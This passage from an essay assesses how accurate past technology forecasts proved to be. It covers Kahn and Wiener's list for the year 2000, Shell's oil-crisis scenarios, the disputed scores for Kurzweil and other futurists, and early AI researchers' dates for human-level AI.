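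The hit rate also depends on which items are counted. The book also lists 25 "less likely" developments and ten "radical possibilities", which bring the total to 135. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they did not believe any of the ten would happen by 2000. Pooling all 135 and counting only what came true gives a lower hit rate than Albright's, partly because developments that Kahn and Wiener rightly doubted count as misses.

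### Why computing did better

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were accurate, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other fields, which included transport, health, materials and defence. If computers and communication made up a fifth of the list, about 36% of the forecasts in the other eight fields combined were accurate.

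Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper. Greater capability makes more complex applications possible. Lower cost encourages experimentation, so more people learn the technology and contribute to it, which keeps the trend going.

This is plausible, but Albright identified the trend with 33 years of hindsight. Forecasters in 1967 could see steady progress in other fields too. Kay points out that people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and could cross in about six hours by jet thirty years later. Someone who extended that trend would have expected the giant supersonic jets on Kahn and Wiener's list, yet the crossing still took about six hours at the end of the century. Kay argues that forecasters who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and drugs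 would have expected far more progress than occurred, and that electronics was the one large exception.

Cost may explain the difference between the two cases. Computers became both faster and cheaper, whereas flying faster than sound used much more fuel per passenger. Computing also met less resistance. A company could buy a computer without a licence, but supersonic flights, nuclear reactors and new drugs all needed official approval, and many people objected to supersonic flights and reactors. So Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is sound only if forecasters also ask what would stop them.

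The computing forecasts may also have been easier. Large American companies were already using computers in 1967, so "pervasive" business use was a fairly safe prediction. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, notes that there is no baseline, such as a poll of other experts taken at the time, to compare the hundred forecasts with.

### The cost of being nearly certain

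In the book, Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible opinion could be found that each of the hundred innovations was very likely before 2000, usually long before. They added that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Suppose this means that they gave each forecast a probability of 92.5%. With 45% correct, their Brier score is

B = 0.45 × (1 − 0.925)² + 0.55 × (0 − 0.925)² ≈ 0.003 + 0.471 ≈ 0.47

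Giving every forecast a 50% probability would have scored 0.25. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 55 forecasts that failed. The computing and communication forecasts were 80% correct, so the same confidence on those alone would have scored about 0.18, which is better than 0.25.

The result depends on the authors' confidence and the hit rate, both of which are doubtful. The next table varies them, using the same probability for every item.

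| Probability given to each forecast | 45% correct (Albright) | 49% correct (Hines) | 74% correct (Hines, with near misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 77.5% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 65% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

If the predictions are judged strictly, even a forecaster who was only 65% confident in them did worse than a coin flip. Kahn and Wiener beat a coin flip only if every near miss counts as a hit. They were probably more confident in some predictions than in others, and if they were most confident about computers, their real score would be better than the one in the table.

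Muehlhauser finds it hard to imagine that they expected more than 90 of such radical, specific forecasts to come true. They may have meant only that they agreed most of the items had a "great likelihood", perhaps between 65% and 90%. But he rejects this reading because they called the 25 "less likely" developments even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If all hundred main forecasts were likelier than that, each must have had a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

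This conclusion can be disputed. The book was not, by its own account, an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. The 25 may also have been meant as less likely on the whole, in which case the two ranges could overlap. Innovation in an "area" is also a weaker claim than success. There was certainly innovation in weather forecasting, for instance, whether or not forecasts became as reliable as people had hoped.

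Muehlhauser thinks the disclaimer applies to the book's broad pictures of the future and not to its specific technology forecasts. He seems right, because a list of things that will "almost certainly" happen is a list of predictions. That phrase also fits his reading of the forecasters' confidence better than the milder phrase does.

### From Kahn's scenarios to Shell's

Kahn and Wiener warned that a surprise-free projection could be the most probable of a thousand possibilities and still be very improbable, so their eight alternative futures can't fairly be faulted just for not coming true. But the eight share some assumptions that can be checked. In Daedalus, they assumed few and minor frontier changes in the established nations, and their world of 2000 still had a Soviet Union with 350 million people and a separate East Germany. None of the eight allowed for the breakup of the Soviet Union.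 Their forecast of world population was more accurate, at 6.4 billion compared with an actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adapted Kahn's approach. In 1965 the company had introduced a computerised planning system that looked six years ahead and, in effect, assumed that existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, an economist who led Shell's scenario work for most of the 1970s, describes the scenario method that replaced this system in *Scenarios* (1985). He argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right, so companies trust them until conditions change and the forecasts fail. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

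Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French company. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might or might not open its oil market, which made four scenarios. He found that combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's planners then began to separate uncertainties from "predetermined" events, which had already happened but whose consequences had not yet appeared. Wack's example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which people downstream can expect a flood within days. The planners also studied what each government and company in the oil market wanted. Then they wrote a small number of stories about the future and discussed them with managers.

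Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted a simpler form of scenario planning at the consultancy Global Business Network. Consultants and clients choose two important uncertainties, draw them as the axes of a square, and write a story for each of the four corners. The client then looks for a strategy that would work in all four. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) says that this matrix was never central to Shell's practice. It looks much like the French experiment that Wack found unhelpful, although well-researched axes could avoid the problem.

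Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, defend scenarios as plausible stories, not predictions. According to *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, in Polytechnique Insights, Wack aimed to change managers' mental models, the picture of the world on which they base decisions. This is a reasonable aim, but admirers of scenarios often credit them with prediction as well. According to strategy+business, for example, scenarios gave Shell's directors advance warning of the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union. Anyone who counts scenarios that resemble later events as successes must also count those that don't as failures.

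A scenario's resemblance to later events may also mean very little. If the axes of a matrix are "high or low growth" and "strict or loose regulation", any future will fall into one of the four quadrants. A better test is whether the claims common to all the scenarios came true, and whether anything the planners ruled out happened.

### The oil crisis of 1973

Shell's most famous success passes part of this test. Wack lists several definite conclusions that Shell's long-range studies had reached by 1971. The oil market would switch from favouring buyers to favouring sellers, and there would soon be almost no spare production capacity. Arab governments would limit output to make their oil last, and Gulf producers might dominate the world energy market for 10 to 15 years.

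For Iran, the planners compared expected production with expected discoveries and found that reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink. They concluded that Iran would stop trying to sell more oil and try to raise the price instead.

The switch came in October 1973, when Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo during a war with Israel. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. The producers' power lasted about 13 years, until prices collapsed in 1986. The 1971 conclusions were very good on direction and duration.

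The scenarios were less accurate on numbers and dates. All four company-wide scenarios from 1971 assumed that producing countries would raise their share of oil revenue in 1975, when an agreement was due for renegotiation. Wack's chart of that share runs to 1985, on a scale that stops at $5 a barrel in 1970 dollars. By January 1974 the producers were already taking about $7, or roughly $5.50 in 1970 dollars. Managers also found these scenarios useless for making decisions.

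Shell's later scenarios were more specific. Wilkinson and Kupers report that the company issued six in January 1973, including one in which a late response to an energy gap sent prices spiralling upwards. It issued two more, about the likelihood of a shortage, nine months later, at about the time the embargo began. It is not surprising that one of eight scenarios in a year resembled what happened. The planners had also by then declared business as usual implausible, which is stronger evidence of foresight because the claim was testable and correct.

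Without using scenarios, anyone who closely studied supply, demand and the producers' interests could have reached much the same view of the coming crisis as Shell's planners. The historian Madureira credits three men with guessing what was ahead and says their predictions "almost succeeded". Two were Wack and his colleague Ted Newland, but the third, James Akins, was an American diplomat with no part in Shell's scenario work.

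### Did scenarios improve decisions?

The fairest test of scenarios as an aid to decisions is whether companies that used them decided better than their rivals, and there is little evidence that they did. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies which found that organised foresight helps them notice and interpret change, but managers in such surveys are usually judging their own efforts. Shell's directors largely ignored its scenarios of the 1980s, and the company nearly ended the programme at least three times.

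Shell may also have had aims that did not depend on accurate scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), a study of Shell's scenario programme up to 1976, proposes that oil companies adopted scenario thinking to protect their interests and manage public expectations, including environmental concerns.

Wack compares Shell with its rivals in 1981. After war broke out between Iran and Iraq, other oil companies built up their stocks, while Shell sold its excess before a glut developed and prices collapsed. Because the companies faced the same market, this comparison is better evidence than a story that resembles later events. But it covers a single decision and comes from Wack, who had run the department.

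## Popular futurists and the extension of trends

Shell's planners distrusted forecasts that assumed existing trends would continue, but popular authors wrote bestsellers based on such forecasts. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler argued that change was speeding up in almost everything people could measure. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose companies developed reading machines for the blind and speech-recognition software, has made a similar argument about computers since 1990. His record is unusually easy to check because he has published well over a hundred dated predictions and several people have scored them.

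### From a curve to a changed world

Trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by extending a measured past trend, takes four steps in books like these. Authors choose something that has been growing, such as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. They fit an exponential curve to it, assuming that it doubles at regular intervals. They also assume that when the current technology nears its limits, a new one will keep the curve going. Finally, they predict how people will live and work with the resulting technology.

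The curve supplies the date. If the doubling time is T, the wait for a quantity to reach a target is

t = T × log₂(target ÷ present level)

A thousandfold improvement in computing power takes about ten doublings, which is 15 years if each takes 18 months and 20 years if each takes two years. This small difference in doubling time matters much more in a forecast of how powerful computers will be in a given year. After 20 years, the faster rate gives about a 10,000-fold increase and the slower one about a 1,000-fold increase.

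Luu, a software engineer who published a long study of futurists in 2022, observes that Toffler often chose trends that were about to stop. One was the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit.

Kurzweil made a similar mistake about life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, accepts that medical progress used to be linear, but says it will become exponential now that medicine is an information technology. His "law of accelerating returns" covers only information technologies, and he decides which industries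 count, so he can exclude some counterexamples.

Fitting the curve is also difficult. Kurzweil claims that the computing power a dollar buys has grown "doubly exponentially" for 110 years, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Luu objects that one data point from before silicon chips helps to bend the curve upwards. Chip engineers of the time expected the recent speed-up to be temporary, and they knew that smaller transistors would soon stop making processors much faster. In 2010 Kurzweil replied to doubters with graphs that extended to 2008. Both arguments have some merit. Chips kept doing more calculations in total by doing many at once, but programs that could not be split into parallel parts gained little.

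Kurzweil expects new technologies to keep the trend going because they have done so before, when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. This history does not show which technology will come next. Kurzweil predicted that lattices of carbon nanotubes would be the main material for computing by 2019. In *Visions* (1997), the physicist Michio Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020 and optical, molecular or DNA computers to take over. Manufacturers stayed with silicon. Kurzweil did better with three-dimensional chips, which became standard for storage in the 2010s.

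Forecasters can be right about a trend and still be wrong about how it will change daily life. In *Futurewise* (1998), the business author Patrick Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. The price did fall, but people bought mobile phones and broadband instead.

### Kurzweil on machines and work

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He was also right that portable computers would connect people to worldwide networks of libraries and databases. About 2 million people had internet access in 1990, and 124 million had it in 2000. But he could have reached this second prediction by expecting other countries to follow France. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie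 points out that by 1987 the French were using almost three million terminals of a national online service, Minitel, to look up telephone numbers, buy train tickets and chat with strangers.

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains predictions for 2009, 2019 and later dates. The table lists six of the predictions for 2009, with the verdicts he published in 2010.

| Prediction for 2009 | Situation at the end of 2009 | Kurzweil's verdict |
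|---|---|---|
| People create most text by dictating to a computer | People typed most text; a popular dictation app for phones had just come out | Partially correct |
| Intelligent assistants are a primary way to use information services | Siri, an early voice assistant, came out in February 2010 | Partially correct |
| At least half of all transactions are online | True of currency trading, but online sales were about 4% of US retail trade | Correct |
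| Most portable computers have no keyboard | True if phones, cameras and music players count, false of laptops | Correct |
| There is a strong trend for colleagues to work in different places | Remote work was growing, but the prediction gives no figure | Correct |
| The economy has expanded continuously for ten years, "despite occasional corrections" | The United States had just been through its deepest recession since the 1930s | Correct |

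The predictions for 2019 went further: most workers would spend most of their time learning new skills, most business dealings would involve a simulated person, and reliable household robots would be everywhere. None of these had happened by 2019.

### Scores from 94% to 7%

In January 2010 Kurzweil told a critic that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 108 predictions for 2009, of which 102, or 94%, were correct or "essentially correct". By October he had found 147 predictions in the same book and judged 127 of them, or 86%, to meet that standard. He considered 115 of those entirely correct and thought the other 12 were likely to come true within a year or two. He counted three predictions as wrong.

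The first large independent check was *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (Armstrong, 2013). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, which describes the method, the volunteers gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. They were told not to give him the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording, and not to mark him down for obvious predictions.

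Of the volunteers' 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, gave harsher ratings, at 30% and 57% respectively.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the ratings as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The worst failures were about virtual reality, which Kurzweil had expected to be good enough to fool people about who was in the room with them.

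Luu's score was much lower. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited a Wikipedia list of predictions to support the 86% figure. Luu graded that list and found that 4 of 59 predictions, or 7%, had come true as written. Including some borderline items raises the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

| Scorer | Predictions | Share counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
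| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86%, or 78% without near misses |
| Armstrong, nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% of ratings |
| Armstrong, second group | The same statements | 30% of ratings |
| Armstrong, 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% of ratings, half of them only "weakly true" |
| Luu | 59 from several books, mostly for 2019 | 7% |

The choice of predictions accounts for much of the spread. More than half of Luu's list was for 2019, and even Armstrong's volunteers gave Kurzweil only 24% for that year. How scorers divide the text also matters. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first half was false and the second trivially true, so he gets half marks if scorers count these as two predictions and none if they count them as one. Another example is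 his forecast that workers would spend most of their time learning. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, includes a milder claim that learning would be a growing part of most jobs, which is much harder to call false.

The scorers also interpreted the same predictions differently. Kurzweil marked "Cables are disappearing" as correct because he had not said they would be gone, while Luu marked it wrong because they were still everywhere in 2022. Kurzweil counted displays built into eyeglasses as a success because some existed. Luu replied that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so use by a few specialists did not make the prediction correct.

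Luu is more convincing on both, but a strict reading can undervalue predictions that are partly right. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because the word "and" required both to be in wide use. Neural networks were in wide use by then and have since transformed computing, so Luu counted one of the most valuable forecasts on the list as a failure.

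Counting near misses as correct adds only 8 points to Kurzweil's score, so they matter less than the argument about them suggests. He defends counting them with a scene from his own film, in which a computer passes a test of human-like conversation in 2033, four years later than he predicted. He says that he would lose his bet but his vision would be essentially right, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This defense is reasonable for a forecast made thirty years ahead but weaker for one about consumer products ten years ahead. Kurzweil himself says that he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and Rennie notes that a company that had planned around widespread speech translation in the 2000s could have been in trouble.

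Luu also objects to how people quote the 2019 audit, because 12% is the share of ratings, not predictions, that were "true". After averaging the ratings for each prediction, Luu found that only three of the 105 rounded to "true". But this test is as severe as the one Albright used on Kahn and Wiener, because a few dissenters can outweigh a large majority. Counting the predictions that most raters judged "true" would be fairer than using either figure.

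Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging himself. Armstrong thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, but nobody has measured how often predictions like these would come true by chance. Luu found that the correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the forecast that the world economy would not collapse.

### The date of 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast is still open. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI for 2029, meaning a computer that can pass the Turing test because judges who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on the forecast. In 2010 Rennie reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers, who called the timetable highly unrealistic.

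Kurzweil's forecast looks realistic in December 2026. AI systems converse fluently, write working software and do research-level mathematics, and people often mistake them for humans in short written exchanges. His Turing test bet is harder to win, because its rules require each judge to interview every candidate for two hours. Matching people across the full range of intellectual work is harder still, and current systems are less dependable than skilled people on long, open-ended projects. Kurzweil could miss by a few years and still have been closer than most of the experts who dismissed him. He was less accurate about the method, since he expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain, and today's systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text.

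Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extended the same hardware trend in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion calculations per second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both predictions were met early, as Virginia Tech exceeded this speed in 2003 with a cluster of Apple computers that cost about $5 million, and a $500 games console could reach it by 2020.

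However, neither machine could think. By common estimates, training a leading language model of 2023 took roughly 10²⁵ calculations, which would have taken Moravec's machine about 30,000 years. Running a trained model takes far fewer, so his figure may not be absurd for running a mind, but it left out the calculations needed to train one.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. That difference is about 11 doublings, which take 11 to 22 years if computers double in power every one to two years, so two forecasters can disagree this much about the brain and still give dates in the same half-century. Kurzweil expected a $4,000 computer to reach his figure in 2019, but by the usual measure, a computer at that price was still hundreds of times too slow that year. He may still be right about 2029 despite missing this milestone.

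### Futurists and insiders

Luu's larger aim was to find out which forecasting methods work. To avoid picking people for their results, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, then graded their predictions as written. Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and Kaku 3%, though Kaku's score covers only about the first half of his book. Buckminster Fuller, Gerard O'Neill and Jacque Fresco had made few predictions whose dates had passed, and Luu found none that had come true.

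Most of Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score. Toffler did predict that flexible "adhocracies" would replace bureaucracies between 1995 and 2020, but Luu counters that technology has also helped many employers watch their staff more closely. Naisbitt, the author of *Megatrends*, measured how much space newspapers gave to each subject, on the theory that a new concern must push out an old one. Luu thought Naisbitt's general picture of the future was better than most, but found only one concrete prediction, which was wrong.

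For contrast, Luu looked at people who are not usually called futurists. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and scored 50%. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, by Bill Gates and others, gave no clear dates for their predictions, but Luu found their picture of the internet remarkably accurate. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets.

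Luu concludes that good forecasters know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. Caplan is an exception, since he mostly takes the safe side of bets against people with extreme views. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month.

The comparison is weak evidence, as Luu partly admits. Luu chose the second group by recalling people with decent records, so its success is no surprise. Luu defends the choice of Yegge on the grounds that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. But Yegge was forecasting over a shorter period than most of the futurists, and in his own industry.

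Some well-informed people still made poor predictions. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book and had the lowest score of the three. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, had equally good information when he said the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share. The production engineers who predicted the automatic factory in the 1970s knew their field as well as anyone. Luu's experience at Google suggests that insiders may only see a trend earlier, which helps most over a few years. In 2013, Google's internal data made the importance of mobile phones obvious, while some outside companies were still missing it years later.

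### The case that the record is "fine"

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, also published in 2022, is more favourable. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. He wanted to answer the objection that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. He therefore had a stake in the result, but he published the data and invited readers to judge for themselves.

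Karnofsky asked a small company, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are famous as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions and rated each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous/near miss. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Karnofsky used only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. His hit rates exclude the ambiguous/near-miss predictions, and the table adds a column that counts them as misses.

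| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the rest are misses | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected vehicles that travelled a foot or two above the ground. Clarke said in 1964 that in perhaps fifty years satellites might let someone do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as they could from London. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was really bad, since many of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel.

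Luu replied that Karnofsky had counted near misses as correct. Some of the "correct" items were also hardly predictions. One was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and another said that computers "may well" be used to foster creativity. Arb itself warned that the predictions were usually very vague. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Restricting the data to difficult, dated predictions about technology removes much of this problem but leaves very few predictions. Asimov's 83% hit rate in that category is based on five correct predictions out of six, with four more excluded as ambiguous or near misses.

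Still, Luu accepts that the three novelists did significantly better than the professional futurists, even when the novelists' near misses are counted against them. Different graders scored the two groups by different rules, so the size of the gap means little. But Arb's results are evidence against the idea that forecasts made decades ahead are nearly always wrong.

Karnofsky also separates being right from knowing how likely one is to be right. He sees hit rates of 40% to 50% in several studies, including Albright's study of Kahn and Wiener's predictions, and thinks the forecasters' main fault was overconfidence. He argues that current forecasts of advanced AI should be better than the novelists' casual guesses, because the people making them spend thousands of hours on the evidence and state probabilities. He thinks these forecasts would be worth taking seriously if they were only as good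 as Asimov's, or even Heinlein's.

Luu doubts that the extra work helps as much as Karnofsky believes. One of the main reports Karnofsky relied on estimates the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, by 2100. Its model gives a 34% chance if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 and 88% if computing power becomes unlimited. Much of the result therefore depends on a guess about future hardware prices, which Luu says came from someone without deep expertise in chips. Stating the result as a probability does not make that guess any better. A 50% hit rate across an author's predictions also does not mean that any particular one has a 50% chance of coming true, especially if it forecasts something that has never happened before.

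## Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI

Several of the scientists who founded AI research in the 1950s expected human-level AI, meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work people do, within a few decades. The founders mostly relied on their own sense of how fast the work was going, while Kurzweil and Moravec calculated their dates from the price of computing. The founders rarely defined human-level AI this clearly, which makes some of their forecasts hard to score.

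### The founders' dates

In a 1957 talk, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs. None of this had clearly happened by 1967.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, examined the original texts of many early predictions. The table lists the main ones with a date.

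| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 | Nothing close by then |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Still not true in 2026 |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that can learn like a child and design a better one | 1978 | Nothing close by then |
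| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so by the 1990s | Not solved by then |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | 1984–2004 | Nothing close by then |

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, was unusually careful to state his uncertainty. In 1959 he estimated that human-level AI would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which put it between 1972 and 1989, assuming it arrived within a century. By 1970 he had moved his central date from 1979 to 1994, so his expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24. The ranges he gave in both forecasts ended too soon.

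Good's cost estimate was closer. In 1962 he guessed about $500 million, or roughly $5 billion in today's money, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year developing their models.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. No machine had done so by the time he died in 2016, but the forecast wasn't wrong, because he had said only that it might happen.

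Some early researchers were optimistic partly because they believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and that the same principles would work on other problems. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

Other forecasts from those years were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily important thinking by themselves before 1980. Until then, he expected people to set the goals and computers to do the routine work. He allowed 15 years for this partnership but added that it might last 10 or 500. People and computers largely divided the work this way for the next sixty years.

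### What Simon meant by "any work"

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Critics often quote this statement but seldom include the rest of the passage, in which he applied the economic principle of comparative advantage: a company should give machines the tasks at which their advantage over people is greatest, even if machines are better at everything.

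Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or tidy two rooms, while a person can process five invoices or tidy one room. The machine is faster at both jobs. But for every room it tidies, 50 invoices go unprocessed, compared with five if the person does it. As long as machines are scarce, the company does best to have the machine process invoices and the person tidy rooms.

Simon concluded that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem-solving, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. He expected people to do less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

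Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI at all. The doubt is reasonable, since Simon expected people to stay competitive at some kinds of thinking. But people can keep a comparative advantage in work that machines can also do, and Simon made a separate forecast, without exceptions, of what machines would be able to do. That forecast was therefore badly wrong, though his employment forecast was much better, because digger drivers and care workers were still in demand long after 1980.

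### The Life magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast attributed to any of the founders may not be genuine. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years and would reach genius level a few months later. Other researchers supposedly thought 15 years was more realistic.

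Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and later called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, complained that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw. The article also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

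Minsky's account also has weaknesses. Muehlhauser could not locate the long rebuttal that Minsky is said to have written. Decades later, Minsky recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that AI would take "four to four hundred years". McCarthy was giving a similar range, five to five hundred years, by 1972, but that does not show what Minsky believed in 1970. Scorers should leave the Life quotation out of Minsky's record and rely on the 1967 forecast, which he published himself and which was wrong.

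### The 1972 poll

A few famous scientists may not have been typical of their field. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. By Muehlhauser's count, 27% expected a computing system with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

The poll seems to have offered only five answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years would have had to round up or down. This may explain why *Michie Survey*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, summarizes the results differently, saying that almost everyone expected to wait more than 20 years. Michie did not explain how the respondents were chosen, and nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were.

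The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, according to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*. ChatGPT, released that November, was not as capable as an adult in every area, so strictly the 42% who expected a longer wait were right. But the people who answered "50 years" were far closer than Simon or Good. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a shorter wait. Their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 24 years away, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

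The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues listed products that AI research might lead to. They then ran a Delphi survey in which AI experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. Firschein and his colleagues thought machines were still far from anything as complex as human thought.

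Researchers then largely stopped giving dates. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser studied has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. Even the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems.

### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in the published dates. They started from 257 AI predictions that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

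Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50% chance, or the median of a group of experts' predictions. He used dates unchanged from people who had predicted only AI weaker or stronger than human level.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the date that Armstrong's method assigns to a forecast. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the method could date their forecasts 50 years apart.

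Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories, the first being that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it. If the theory were true, older people would also have predicted clearly shorter waits for AI, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017).

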